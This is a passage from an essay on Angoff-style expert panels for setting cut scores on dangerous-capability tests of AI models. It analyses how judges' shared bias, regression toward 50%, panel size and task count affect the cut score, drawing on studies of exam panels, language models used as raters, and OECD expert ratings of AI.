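Another defense is that errors in individual ratings don't matter as long as the total is right. If a panel rates one task 15 points too high and another 15 points too low, the cut score is unaffected. Not all of the method's defenders would accept this. Plake, Impara and Irwin (1999) call the accuracy of the item estimates "crucial" to the validity of the pass mark in *Validation of Angoff-based Predictions of Item Performance*. But the arithmetic is sound, and unrelated errors largely cancel on a long test.

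Benton checked how far the experts' errors cancel out by randomly splitting a 39-question mathematics exam into two halves worth 50 marks each, 100 times. In 28 of the splits, the half the experts' judgments implied was harder was easier. Some halves that the experts judged equally hard differed by about five marks. The test was demanding because random halves of one exam are usually similar, and it used the experts' comparisons of questions instead of Angoff ratings. Still, an error of five marks in 50 would change the result for many candidates.

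Errors in the same direction don't cancel. On Novaković's first test, the errors on the 27 questions partly offset each other, but the pass mark was still about three marks above the borderline students' average.

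## How judges' errors move the cut score

How much of an error is left in the cut score depends on whether all the judges share it and whether it affects every item. To see this, it helps to write each rating as a sum of five parts:

pᵢⱼ = πᵢ + B + Tᵢ + Lⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the rating that judge j gives item i, and πᵢ is the borderline candidate's true probability of success on that item. B is a bias that every judge has on every item, such as a belief that AI models are better at hacking than they are. Tᵢ is a mistake that all the judges make about item i, perhaps because none of them noticed a shortcut. Lⱼ is how much higher or lower judge j tends to rate than the other judges, and eᵢⱼ is random error, such as a lapse of attention.

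Adding judges averages out their leanings, and adding items averages out the mistakes about single items. Adding either also reduces the random error. If the errors are independent, the effect of each is divided by the square root of the number being averaged, so halving the effect of the leanings takes four times as many judges. The table shows the results for invented error sizes, in percentage points of the maximum score.

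| Part of the rating | Typical size in one rating | Left in the cut score: 20 tasks, 12 judges | 20 tasks, 48 judges | 80 tasks, 12 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bias (B) | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Shared mistakes about single tasks (T) | 10 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Judges' own leanings (L) | 10 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Random error (e) | 15 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bias that judges share adds the most error to the cut score, although it is the smallest error in any one rating. The National Research Council warned that a constant error in the item estimates accumulates in the total even if the judges know which items are harder.

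The standard error measures only how much the judges differ, so it doesn't reflect errors they all share. In the invented example with five judges and eight tasks, it was 0.25 tasks. If all five judges had rated every task 15 percentage points too high, the cut score would have been 1.2 tasks too high, and the standard error would still have been 0.25 tasks.

Choosing judges who lean the same way can also bias the cut score. Shulruf, Coombes and colleagues (2018) point out in *Cut-scores revisited* that differences between judges are not ordinary random error, since they may come from the judges' expertise and opinions. They add that an unbalanced panel skews the result whatever method it uses. If people who work on AI safety tend to give high ratings, a panel of 50 of them will be about as biased as a panel of ten.

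### Twenty hard tasks

Suppose a dangerous-capability test has 20 tasks, and a model that is just barely dangerous has a 20% chance of succeeding at each. The right cut score is 4. The judges realize that the tasks are hard, but they shift every rating halfway toward 50%, a simplified version of a tendency seen on exam panels. They therefore write 35% for each task, which raises the cut score to 7.

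If the tasks are independent, a just-dangerous model scores at least 4 about 59% of the time but at least 7 only about 9% of the time. Even a model with a 30% chance of solving each task, well past the threshold, would count as safe on about 61% of runs. In practice, a model that solves one task is often more likely to solve the others. Scores would then spread out more, and a just-dangerous model would reach 7 somewhat more often, but the cut score would still be three tasks too high.

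A longer test makes matters worse because it measures more precisely, so a just-dangerous model is more likely to fall below the misplaced cut score. With 80 such tasks, the right cut score is 16 and the panel's is 28, which the model would reach about once in 800 runs.

More generally, suppose the judges pull each rating a fraction k of the way toward some middle value m. If there are I items and the average true probability is π̄, then

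error in the cut score = I × k × (m − π̄)

In the example, the error raises the cut score by 20 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3 tasks. The error is zero if the average true probability equals the middle value, and negative if the test is easy enough that the average is higher. The table shows the error for four 20-task tests when judges' estimates again move halfway toward the middle value.

| True chance on each task | Right cut score | Panel's cut score | Just-dangerous model reaches the right score | It reaches the panel's score |
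|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 7 | 59% | 9% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 59% | 59% |
| 80% | 16 | 13 | 63% | 97% |
| 20% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 10 | 10 | 61% | 61% |

On the easy test, the panel would catch nearly every just-dangerous model but also restrict many weaker ones. A model with a 65% chance of passing each task would score 13 or higher about 60% of the time.

The strength of the pull in this example is realistic, since the ratings on Wyse's medical-imaging panels were less than half as spread out as the calculated probabilities. But the pull may not be toward 50%, as the example assumes. Judges who know that the average task has a 20% chance, but can't tell the tasks apart, could write 20% for all of them and get the total right, so a pull toward the test's own average doesn't change the total. Wyse's results can't show which value the judges were pulled toward, because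 the calculated probabilities came from the panels' own cut scores.

### New judges and the 50% mark

Medical education offers some support for the 50% figure. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* describes novice judges drifting toward ratings of around 50%. The paper mentions this as background and gives no data for it, but its main results are consistent with it.

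The paper compared ways of setting the pass mark on 26 multiple-choice exams at a British medical school. Among them were the Angoff method, which the school had used, and a formula that predicts how borderline students will do on each question from how the whole class did. On average, 15% of students failed under Angoff and 14% under the formula. But the Angoff failure rate varied much more between exams, with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points against 5.8, and it rose more steeply as the average exam score fell.

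If judges' estimates were pulled toward the middle, failure rates would vary in this way. The pass mark wouldn't fall far enough on a hard exam, so too many students would fail, and it wouldn't rise far enough on an easy exam, so too few would. Some of the variation may have other causes, though. A weak class lowers the average score and should have a higher failure rate, and a formula that uses the students' results can adjust to each exam in a way that a panel working in advance can't.

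### Easy and hard halves of a real test

The American national school test provides a more direct check. After judges set its cut scores in 1992, the National Academy of Education's evaluators recalculated them twice, once from the easy questions alone and once from the hard questions alone. The National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017) reprints the results on the test's reporting scale, which already allows for question difficulty. Judges who kept the same borderline pupil in mind throughout should therefore have arrived at the same cut score from either set.

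The hard questions gave a higher cut score than the easy ones in all 18 comparisons, across two subjects, three grades and three levels. The gaps ranged from 16 to 38 points, on a scale where pupils in one grade have a standard deviation of about 40. For the basic level in fourth-grade mathematics, the easy questions gave a cut score of 187.4, which 82% of pupils reached, and the hard ones gave 205.8, which 66% reached. For the proficient level in the same grade, 46% of pupils reached the cut score from the easy questions and 16% reached the one from the hard questions.

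The cut scores are on a scale that already adjusts for difficulty, so higher cut scores for hard questions mean that the judges did not adjust their ratings enough. The National Academies' report treats this pattern as a sign that the judges took difficulty into account. That would be a fair reading if the cut scores were percentages of correct answers, but then the hard questions would have lower cut scores. In 1999, the National Research Council listed such differences as an inconsistency because they make the cut score depend on the mix of questions in the test.

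The Council also suggested that judges might push their ratings toward 0% or 100%, for instance by rounding 95% up to 100%. If this had been the main tendency, the hard questions would have produced the lower cut scores. Some judges may still do this when a rating is already close to 0% or 100%, which would make the cut score too low on a dangerous-capability test full of very hard tasks.

Shared bias can also differ between types of question. For the basic level in fourth-grade mathematics, judges' ratings implied a cut score of 190.8 on multiple-choice questions and 218.3 on short-answer questions. For the proficient level the two were almost identical, and researchers have found no definitive explanation. A panel that rates both quiz questions and hacking tasks should therefore calculate the cut score implied by each type before combining them.

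*A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting* (Wyse, 2009), a later study of the same national test, is more favorable to the method. It examined a 2005 pilot panel in mathematics. Inconsistent ratings could greatly change the share of students who reached an individual judge's cut score, but they had little effect on the share who reached the group's, except at the basic level. Many of the individual errors evidently canceled out. The exception is a concern for dangerous-capability tests because basic is the lowest of the three levels, so its borderline student finds the questions hardest. Like Wyse's later analysis of the medical-imaging panels, this study checks only whether the ratings are consistent, so it would not detect a wrong cut score if all the judges had the same one in mind.

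Switching methods may not remove the problem. In the bookmark method, judges receive a booklet of questions in order of difficulty and mark the point where a borderline candidate would probably start to fail. *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* found that when judges were given booklets of different difficulty, their cut scores depended on which booklet they had.

Other shared errors can move the cut score in the opposite direction. Judges tend to give lower ratings to items they can't answer, and Clauser and Hambleton (2014) suggest that requiring them to rate unfamiliar items can lower the pass mark. On a danger test, security specialists might underrate a model on biology tasks for this reason while overrating it on hard hacking tasks. The two errors would then partly cancel by chance.

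### A simulation of 4,900 panels

Nobody knows the true cut score for a real exam, so Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues used simulations with a known true score in *Insights into the Angoff method*. They simulated panels of 5 to 80 judges rating tests of 5 to 80 items, with 100 panels for each of 49 combinations of panel size and test length. Each judge was assigned levels of accuracy (the size of the judge's random errors), stringency (a tendency to rate high or low) and influence over the other judges in a second round. The researchers then measured how far each panel's cut score fell from the true one.

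For tests of ten or fewer items, adding judges improved the cut score noticeably until the panel had about 30. For longer tests, adding judges beyond 15 to 20 helped little. The paper recommends about 15 judges for a test of 80 or more items and at least 20 for a test of fewer than 15. Many dangerous-capability tests are short, so by this advice they need larger panels than most exams.

In the simulation, a panel's cut score was close to the true one as long as the panel was neither too strict nor too lenient overall. This held even when individual judges made large random errors, because those errors averaged out. Agreement among judges explained only about 5% of the variation in how close panels came to the true cut score. A second round, in which judges influenced each other but saw no test data, barely changed the average error, which was 0.060 before the round and 0.061 after it, in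 the simulation's own units.

The paper concludes that the Angoff method is valid as well as reliable, but the simulation can't support this. Its settings made the judges' errors average out to about zero across panels, so the cut scores had to center on the true cut score. It also left out differences in difficulty between items, so no judge could rate hard items too high and easy ones too low. In terms of the equation above, the simulation included leanings and random error but assumed that the shared bias was zero.

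The advice to mix experts with non-experts also depends on an assumption, based on earlier studies of exams, that experts are stricter. That assumption made mixed panels more balanced in the simulation. If AI specialists and security specialists both overestimate a just-dangerous model, mixing them won't help.

Fifteen judges may be too few even when they differ only in ordinary ways. The paper cites a 1991 calculation by Richard Jaeger that a panel picked at random from a large pool of judges needs at least 87 members for a 95% chance that its cut score falls within one item of the whole pool's.

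### Choosing tasks around the threshold

When judges' ratings are pulled toward 50%, a panel can limit the error in the cut score by rating a set of tasks on which a just-dangerous model's average chance of success is about 50%. Some tasks should be harder than this and some easier, but very hard or very easy ones do little to distinguish models. Suppose a just-dangerous model has a 50% chance of success on each of the 20 tasks in one test, while in another its chance is 5% on ten tasks and 95% on the other ten. Both tests have a cut score of 10, and the pull cancels out on both. A stronger model with three times the odds of success on every task would average 15 on the first test but only 11.2 on the second. Scores on the second test vary less from run to run, but even allowing for that, the first separates the two models almost twice as well.

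Giving credit for milestones is a practical way to make these errors mostly cancel out. In the simulated attack described earlier, a just-dangerous model had a 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% chance of reaching the four stages, for an expected score of 1.9 points. If judges pull each rating halfway toward 50%, the ratings become 70%, 55%, 40% and 30%, and the total rises only to 1.95. If the test gave credit only for finishing, the same habit would triple the rating from 10% to 30%. Giving extra weight to the last stage is sensible for other reasons, but it brings back some of the error.

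Allowing more attempts also moves the ratings toward the middle. If every just-dangerous model has an independent 20% chance per attempt, three attempts give it a 49% chance of at least one success. The number of attempts should depend on what a misuser could do, so allowing more won't always be appropriate.

The organizers need to know how hard the tasks are for a just-dangerous model before the panel has estimated it, and a small pilot with other judges would help. If those judges' ratings are biased toward 50%, an average rating of 50% still means a true average of 50%, but with an average rating of 35%, the true average could be anywhere from 35% down to 20% or less. The organizers could add easier tasks or milestones until the pilot average is near 50%, as long as the new tasks are relevant to the threshold. Trivial exercises would also balance the ratings, but they would weaken the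 evidence of danger.

Removing tasks later can also make the cut score wrong. The mixed test in the table has ten tasks at 20% and ten at 80%. If testers retire five of the easy tasks because every new model solves them, the correct cut score falls from 10 to 6. But the panel had rated those tasks at 65%, so subtracting its ratings gives 6.75. Repeated removals of this kind would push the cut score further above the correct value.

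Balancing easy and hard tasks does not correct for judges' general optimism. An overestimate of 11 percentage points, the size of the gap on Novaković's first test, would raise the cut score of a 20-task danger test by 2.2 tasks, whether the tasks were easy or hard.

### Correcting a known bias

A defender of the method can reply that a bias is a problem only while it is unknown, because organizers who know that judges pull their estimates halfway toward 50% can undo it. In the 20-task example, the pull halves the unbiased cut score and adds 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 tasks, so the judges' cut score of 7 corrects to (7 − 5) / 0.5 = 4.

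The reply is sound, but the correction depends heavily on the assumed strength of the pull. If the judges had pulled only a quarter of the way, they would have written 27.5% and set a cut score of 5.5. The same correction would change this to 1, which is further from the right answer than 5.5 is. It would also double the effect of the judges' leanings and random errors, because it divides them by 0.5 as well.

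Warning judges about pulling their ratings toward the middle is safer but may not be enough. *A Method for Detecting Regression of Hard and Easy Item Angoff Ratings* (Wyse and Babcock, 2019) compares the spread of each judge's ratings with the spread of the expected probabilities. On a real panel, older measures showed that nearly all the judges improved after feedback, but this comparison could still identify some who were pulling their ratings toward the middle.

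An exam board can use real candidates' results to measure its judges' bias and correct for it. No such results exist for a model that is only just dangerous, so a panel setting a cut score for an AI test would have to measure its judges' bias on existing models and assume that they make the same mistakes about an imagined one.

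## How much the cut score depends on the panel, the tasks and the occasion

Even a panel with no overall bias would set a somewhat different cut score if it had different judges, rated different tasks, or met a year later. Generalizability theory provides a way to estimate how much each of these matters by splitting the variation in ratings by source. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced the theory in 1963, and Brennan and Lockwood (1980), in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, applied it to Angoff ratings. Organizers can use these estimates to predict how much steadier a cut score would be with more judges or tasks.

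### Ten teachers and five language models

*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) used a 120-question exam taken by 73 second-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Ten faculty members trained for two hours, saw the correct answers and the students' earlier grades, and estimated what percentage of borderline students would get each question right. They didn't discuss their ratings. Five language models (a GPT model, Grok, DeepSeek, MedGemma and Claude Sonnet 4.5) received the same material and were prompted to act as a faculty expert.

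The faculty's cut score was 69.13% and the models' was 68.94%. The table shows the sources of variation in the individual ratings, in squared percentage points.

| Source of variation | Faculty | Share | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 58.94 | 18.4% | 126.36 | 46.9% |
| Judges | 52.64 | 16.4% | 7.12 | 2.6% |
| Mixed | 209.50 | 65.2% | 136.24 | 50.5% |

The question variance reflects how much the average rating differs from one question to another. The judge variance reflects how much the judges' average ratings differ across the whole exam. The mixed part is the remaining variance, which can come from a pharmacologist finding one genetics question harder than colleagues do, or from a slip of attention. Each judge rated each question only once, so the analysis can't separate real differences of opinion from slips.

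These parts correspond to the errors described in the previous section. Judge variance comes from the judges' individual leanings. Question variance combines real differences in difficulty with mistakes that all the judges share about particular questions, and the two can't be separated using the ratings alone. A bias that every judge has on every question doesn't appear in the table.

### What the reliability coefficients measure

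Kassab and colleagues report two coefficients, each of which runs from 0 to 1. With J judges,

G = question variance / (question variance + mixed variance / J)

Φ = question variance / (question variance + judge variance / J + mixed variance / J)

For the ten faculty members,

G = 58.94 / (58.94 + 20.95) = 0.738

Φ = 58.94 / (58.94 + 5.26 + 20.95) = 0.692

and for the five models,

G = 126.36 / (126.36 + 27.25) = 0.823

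Φ = 126.36 / (126.36 + 1.42 + 27.25) = 0.815

The shares in the table give the same results, since only the ratios matter.

The faculty's coefficients don't show that their pass-fail decisions are acceptably dependable, although the study treats them as a sign of this. Both coefficients measure how well a panel's average ratings distinguish between questions. If all 120 questions were equally hard and every judge knew it, the question variance would be zero and so would both coefficients, however closely one panel's cut score matched another's. G also leaves out how strict or lenient each judge is overall. If the faculty's judge variance had been four times as large, G would still have been 0.738, although the uncertainty in the cut score would have roughly doubled.

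### The standard error of the cut score

The cut score is the average of all the ratings. Averaging over J judges divides the judge variance by J, and averaging over I questions and J judges divides the mixed variance by I × J. The standard error is therefore

standard error = √(judge variance / J + mixed variance / (I × J))

This gives √(5.26 + 0.17) = 2.33 percentage points for the faculty and √(1.42 + 0.23) = 1.28 points for the models. Both match what the study calls root mean squared errors.

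The simpler formula from the five-judge example gives the same answer. The faculty members' individual cut scores ranged from 59.2% to 81.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, and 7.4 / √10 is about 2.3. An organizer who only wants the standard error of one panel can use that formula. Predicting the standard error for a different number of judges or questions requires the separate variances.

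A 95% confidence interval for the faculty's cut score extends about 5.3 points each way, or six questions out of 120. By the same calculation, the two groups' cut scores should differ by about 2 points, so it was partly luck that they came within 0.2 points. The shared information about grades may also have drawn them together. Both cut scores passed the same 52 students, but this is little further evidence of agreement. After the usual deduction for measurement error, the cut scores were 64.67% and 64.48%, which both fall between 77 and 78 correct answers, so they had to pass the same students.

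The formula leaves out the question variance because it assumes that every panel rates the same questions. Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019), in *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, argue that organizers can't simply ignore it. The variation does no harm if the panel rates some questions higher because they are easier, but it adds error to the cut score if the ratings differ for reasons unrelated to real difficulty. Counting all the question variance as error would add 58.94 / 120 under the square root for the faculty and 126.36 / 120 under the one for the models, raising the standard errors to 2.44 and 1.64 points.

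### Why agreement among the models is not accuracy

The correlation between the average ratings and the share of students who answered each question correctly was 0.437 for the faculty and 0.552 for the models. The study did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. The results came from all 73 students, not just borderline ones, so even perfect ratings might not have matched them exactly.

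The models' agreement about how the questions differed accounts for about 82% of the variation in their average ratings (this is what G measures). The students' results account for only about 30% of the variation (0.552 squared). So roughly half of the variation reflects agreement about something other than how hard the students found the questions. The faculty ratings had a similar problem, with corresponding figures of 74% and 19%.

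Language models learn from many of the same textbooks, websites and practice questions, so if that material makes a topic look easier than students find it, all five models may rate the same questions as too easy. This shared error raises the question variance and therefore both coefficients. Kassab and colleagues give a similar warning. They also note that they ran each model only once, so it is unknown how much a model's ratings would change on a second run.

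The models' definitions of the borderline student also differed. DeepSeek's relied on grades near the pass mark, while MedGemma's referred only to the difficulty of the questions. Their cut scores were still within 6 points of each other, so similar cut scores don't prove that judges have the same candidate in mind.

With 20 questions instead of 120 and the same variances, the standard error would be 2.5 points for the ten faculty members and 1.7 for the five models. Counting all the question variance as error would raise both to 3.0 points, eliminating the models' apparent advantage.

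### Separate panels

The standard error from one panel predicts how much the cut score would vary across other panels. Convening another panel tests this directly, and ETS (2011) describes using two panels of educators to find out how reliable a recommended pass mark is.

In some studies, separate panels have reached similar results. Tannenbaum and Kannan (2015), in *Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments*, compared two panels on each of nine licensing tests for educators and found evidence that their results were consistent. Dalum, Paulsson and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests*, had dentists at two Swedish universities rate the same 267 items from three exams. The dentists answered yes, no or maybe, with "maybe" counting as 0.3, and neither panel trained or met to discuss the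 items. The pass marks were between 73% and 75% at one university and between 72% and 74% at the other.

The Swedish panels' ratings of individual items correlated at 0.88 with each other, but only at 0.49 and 0.45 with candidates' actual results. So a second panel with a similar background can confirm that a cut score is repeatable while sharing most of the first panel's mistakes.

Two panels of Malaysian dentists agreed much less closely. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025) divided 12 teachers at one university into two groups of six, matched for experience, specialty and seniority. Each group rated the same 20 multiple-choice and 10 short-answer questions over three rounds, with a discussion before the last round. On the multiple-choice questions, the median pass mark was about 50% in one group and 66% in the other. On the short-answer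 questions, the medians were 52% and 58%, a difference that is not statistically significant with so few judges.

Nobody could have predicted the 16-point gap from either group alone, because the middle half of the judges' multiple-choice pass marks spanned only about 3 points in each group. If that spread had been a fair guide to how much groups differ, two groups of six would usually have come within a point or two of each other. The gap might have come from the discussions or from the moderators, who were different for each group. If there was one right pass mark, at least one group missed it by 8 points or more.

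The most systematic evidence is in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results* (Clauser, Margolis and Clauser, 2014), which analyzed six exercises with three panels each. The differences between panels were negligible in some exercises but made up a large portion of the total error in four of the six. The study concludes that the variation within one panel is best treated as a lower bound on how much the cut score would vary if the exercise were repeated.

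Generalizability theory can include panels as another source of variation. If P panels of J judges each rate the same long test, so that the mixed part is negligible, then

standard error = √(panel variance / P + judge variance / (P × J))

Organizers who run a single panel can't estimate the variance between panels, so they leave it out of the standard error. Suppose judges within a panel differ with a standard deviation of 6 points, and panels differ with a standard deviation of 4. With one panel of 12 judges, the organizers would report a standard error of 1.7 points, but the true standard error would be 4.4.

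### Other occasions

Ratings of human exams seem fairly stable over time. Ricker describes work by Barbara Plake and James Impara in which panels rated the same items in two different years and gave similar estimates. Reliability between the years was as high as within each year. Ho and colleagues describe a 1992 study by John Norcini and Judy Shea, in which four panels set highly consistent pass marks for two medical exams six months apart. In a follow-up two years later, done without any candidates' results, individual estimates varied somewhat, but the average pass marks stayed close to the earlier ones.

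Individual judges may be less steady. In *Standard setting: Comparison of two methods* (George, Haque and Oyebode, 2006), three clinicians repeated their ratings, and the correlations between their earlier and later ratings were only moderately good. Three people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the two results are compatible, because a judge can change many ratings without changing the total if the increases and decreases cancel out.

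### Rating only some of the items

The argument for rating only half the items had relied on simulations such as those in *The Use of Subsets of Test Questions in an Angoff Standard-Setting Method*. Buckendahl, Ferdous and Gerrow (2010), in *Recommending cut scores with a subset of items*, tested the idea with two real panels that gave yes-or-no ratings for a Canadian dental exam. Eighteen judges rated all 300 questions and set a cut score of 214.1. Seventeen other judges rated a random 150 of the questions, and their cut score, doubled to cover the full exam, was 204.4. Using the lower score would have reduced the failure rate from 10.5% to 5.6%.

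Buckendahl and colleagues advise caution about rating only a subset of the questions, which is reasonable for a licensing exam, but their result doesn't show that rating fewer questions caused the 10-point gap between the panels. The random half was slightly harder than the full exam, which explains two or three points, and the panels consisted of different people. Given how much the judges on each panel disagreed, the standard error of the difference between the panels is about 5.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

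*Evaluating the Consistency of Angoff-Based Cut Scores Using Subsets of Items* (Kannan, Sgammato and colleagues, 2015) used generalizability theory, another way to study the question. With the faculty variances from the medical exam, rating a random 60 of the 120 questions would have raised the standard error only from 2.3 to 2.5 points. Rating a subset would add more error on a dangerous-capability test because its tasks differ more. In the five-judge example, the average ratings ran from 8% to 72%. If a 40-task test varied that much, rating a random 20 would raise the standard error from 2.4 points to about 4.4. Choosing easy and hard tasks in proportion would reduce the added error, but with so few tasks it is safer to rate them all.

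### How many judges are enough

Published advice on the number of judges varies. George and colleagues list recommendations of 5 to 10 from Norcini and Shea, 10 to 15 from Gregory Hurtz and Norman Hertz, and 5 to 30 from Michael Zieky and Samuel Livingston.

In *Estimating the Minimum Number of Judges Required for Test-centred Standard Setting*, Fowell, Fewtrell and McLaughlin (2008) calculated how many judges a panel needs to keep the standard error below a chosen limit. In data from Liverpool's medical course, the standard errors ranged from 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. Keeping the standard error below 2 points took at least 10 judges if their ratings were taken before discussion, or 6 if taken after it. Adding questions would have made no significant difference.

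On the exam in the United Arab Emirates, differences in how strict the judges were overall accounted for 97% of the squared standard error, and lengthening the exam would not reduce those differences. The judges disagreed more than Liverpool's average panel did, so the exam would have needed 14 judges to bring the standard error below 2 points and 55 to bring it below 1.

### Agreement after discussion

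Liverpool's lower figure of six judges overstates the benefit of discussion. Discussion brings the judges' ratings closer together, and the formula treats any reduction in disagreement as a gain in precision, so it gives a smaller number of judges.

Suppose five judges estimate that a just-dangerous model would solve 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the tasks on a test, and the right answer is 25%. The judges' average is 40%, with a standard error of 7.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 60%, which includes the right answer. After a discussion, each judge moves halfway toward the average, so the estimates become 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. The average is still 15 points too high, but the standard error has fallen to 3.5 points and the interval, now 30% to 50%, no longer includes the right answer.

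Discussion improves accuracy when one judge knows something the others don't, such as a shortcut through a task, and persuades them. It can reduce accuracy if the most confident judge is mistaken. The standard error can fall in both cases, so a drop doesn't show whether accuracy improved. Buckendahl and colleagues warn that judges may move toward the middle of the group because agreeing is socially comfortable.

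A cut score can also move a long way while the judges converge. In *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, which studied panels on the Korean medical licensing exam, the standard error fell steadily over five rounds while the cut score dropped from 217 to 198 out of 320 questions. In *Standard setting in Australian medical schools*, one school whose judges had to reach a consensus gave 39 items a rating of 50%, which is an easy number to agree on, regardless of how hard the items were.

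Ricker describes a dispute about whether panels should report a standard error after discussion. Robert MacCann and Gordon Stanley argued that they shouldn't, because the formula requires independent judges. Others reply that shared training makes judges dependent even before they begin, and that judges can still think for themselves after hearing the others. Both sides have a point, which is one more reason to report the first-round standard error too.

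### Few tasks and few experts

The table applies the same formula to panels and tests of different sizes, using the faculty variances from the medical exam. The lower figure in each cell leaves out the question variance, and the higher one counts all of it as error. All figures are in percentage points.

| | 10 tasks | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 judges | 3.5–4.3 | 3.1–3.3 | 3.0–3.1 |
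| 12 judges | 2.5–3.5 | 2.2–2.5 | 2.1–2.2 |
| 24 judges | 1.8–3.0 | 1.6–2.0 | 1.5–1.7 |

With 40 tasks or more, only extra judges make much difference to the cut score. With ten tasks, mistakes about individual tasks matter too, and doubling the panel from 12 to 24 helps less if the judges have misjudged which tasks are hard. More tasks are still worthwhile because they make the model's own score steadier. The real figures for a dangerous-capability test are probably higher than these, since the tasks vary more than exam questions and the judges have less experience of the candidate.

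Secrecy makes it harder to find judges. Suppose only 15 people have permission to see a set of tasks about biological weapons, and 12 of them sit on the panel. Under sampling theory, the standard error would shrink by more than half because the panel includes most of the eligible people. The smaller error would correctly reflect how much the other three might change the result, but it wouldn't account for the possibility that all 15 are wrong. That possibility is real if they trained in the same few laboratories and have tested the same few models.

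There may be too few people for a second panel, but organizers can split the 12 into two groups of six that train and discuss separately. If the standard deviation between panels is 4 points, as in the invented example above, this lowers the real standard error from 4.4 points to 3.3. Two groups give only a rough estimate of the panel variance, but they would reveal a gap like the 16 points between the Malaysian groups. Everyone can still meet afterwards to discuss the differences.

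Language models could serve as an inexpensive extra panel and would be most useful for finding tasks on which they and the human judges disagree. Averaging their ratings into the cut score is harder to justify, because the models may share mistakes about what AI systems can do. Most of the models in the medical study ran through ordinary chat websites, where organizers can't enter secret tasks.

### Ratings that go out of date

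The stability of exam ratings over two years is weak evidence that ratings for AI tests would be stable, because borderline dentists change slowly and AI models can change a great deal in that time. Even if the threshold's wording stays the same, the models that only just meet it may have different strengths from the ones the judges imagined. A new training method might make such models much better at reading source code but no better at moving through a network undetected. The right ratings for those tasks would then change, and so might the cut score.

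Changes to the test setup, such as a larger token limit, also make the old ratings outdated. If a task's solution appears online, later models may learn it in training, and the old rating will then be too low for them.

A panel that meets again after a year may have good reasons to change its ratings, but it may also change them by mistake, because judges now picture the stronger models they use every day instead of one that just reaches the threshold. Suppose the average rating rises from 20% to 40% on a 40-task test, which raises the cut score from 8 to 16. The new cut score is right if a model that just reaches the threshold would solve 16 tasks. But if such a model would still solve only 8, a model that scores 12 will count as safe although it is well past the threshold.

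Organizers can get some idea of which has happened by repeating part of the exercise twice. After about a month, a few judges rate ten of the tasks again. The available models have hardly changed by then, so most of the change in their ratings is inconsistency. After six months or a year, those judges and some new ones rate the same ten tasks from the original description and explain every large change. A judge can justify a change by saying that models of this kind turned out to be good at reading source code. Saying that current models can all do the task is not enough, unless the judge can explain why a model that only just fits the description could do it too.

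## When computer scientists rated AI question by question

In 2016 and again in 2021, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, had panels of computer scientists judge whether AI could answer each of the same questions from its adult skills test. The panels rated AI's own success on each question, as Angoff judges would, whereas participants in the cyber workshop described earlier were asked how criminals would do with a model's help.

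The computer scientists' ratings differed from an Angoff panel's in two ways. The experts rated the AI of the day, not a model that only just meets a standard, so their ratings add up to a predicted score rather than a cut score. The 2021 panel also used a scale that mixed how capable AI was with how sure the expert was.

### How the panels worked

The test comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, which about 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 took in its first cycle. The 57 literacy questions use everyday texts such as job postings and emails, and the 56 numeracy questions involve things like budgets, graphs and maps.

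In 2016, 11 computer scientists rated the questions at a two-day meeting by answering yes, maybe or no. The 2021 panel also had 11 members, six of them from the first panel. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes the 2021 procedure. The experts received the questions a week in advance and had two weeks to rate them online. Ten days later, they met by video for four hours, each with a handout showing their own ratings beside the group's average. They discussed the questions they disagreed on most and could then change their answers, but none did.

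The 2021 survey asked how confident the experts were that AI could carry out each task. The scale went up in steps of 25 points from 0% (sure AI would fail) to 100% (sure it would succeed), with 50% labeled "maybe". Experts could also answer "don't know". A rating of 25% meant the expert thought AI probably couldn't do the task, not that it would succeed a quarter of the time. An expert who was certain that AI would get a question right on half its attempts had no way to say so, because 50% meant the expert was unsure. The 2016 scale had a similar problem. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), some experts used "maybe" for real doubt and others for a hesitant yes.

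Nobody had built an AI system for this test, so the experts had to imagine one. They were told to assume a research team had at most one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques. In 2021 the instructions specified one system for all literacy questions and another for all numeracy questions.

To combine the ratings, the OECD counted 0% and 25% as no and 75% and 100% as yes, and left out the maybes. A question counted as one AI could solve if more than half of the remaining experts said yes. This rounds off even more than the yes/no version of the Angoff method does. If six out of ten experts say yes to every question, averaging their answers gives 60%, but the majority rule gives 100%. When the OECD tried averaging instead, rated ability still rose in literacy and fell in numeracy, though by less on the hardest questions.

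| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions AI could solve, 2016 panel | 55% | about 80% |
| Questions AI could solve, 2021 panel | 80% | 66% |
| Questions on which two-thirds of experts agreed, 2021 | 48 of 57 | 18 of 56 |
| "Maybe" and "don't know" ratings, 2021 | 20% | 12% |

The 2021 numeracy figures include four specialists who joined in 2022.

### Literacy

The rise in AI's literacy ratings is believable. Large language models had appeared in 2018, and experts' ratings rose most on the hardest questions, from 20% to 70%. A change in the panel's membership doesn't explain the increase. In the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, the majority ratings of the six returning experts rose from 48% to 85%, more than the full panel's.

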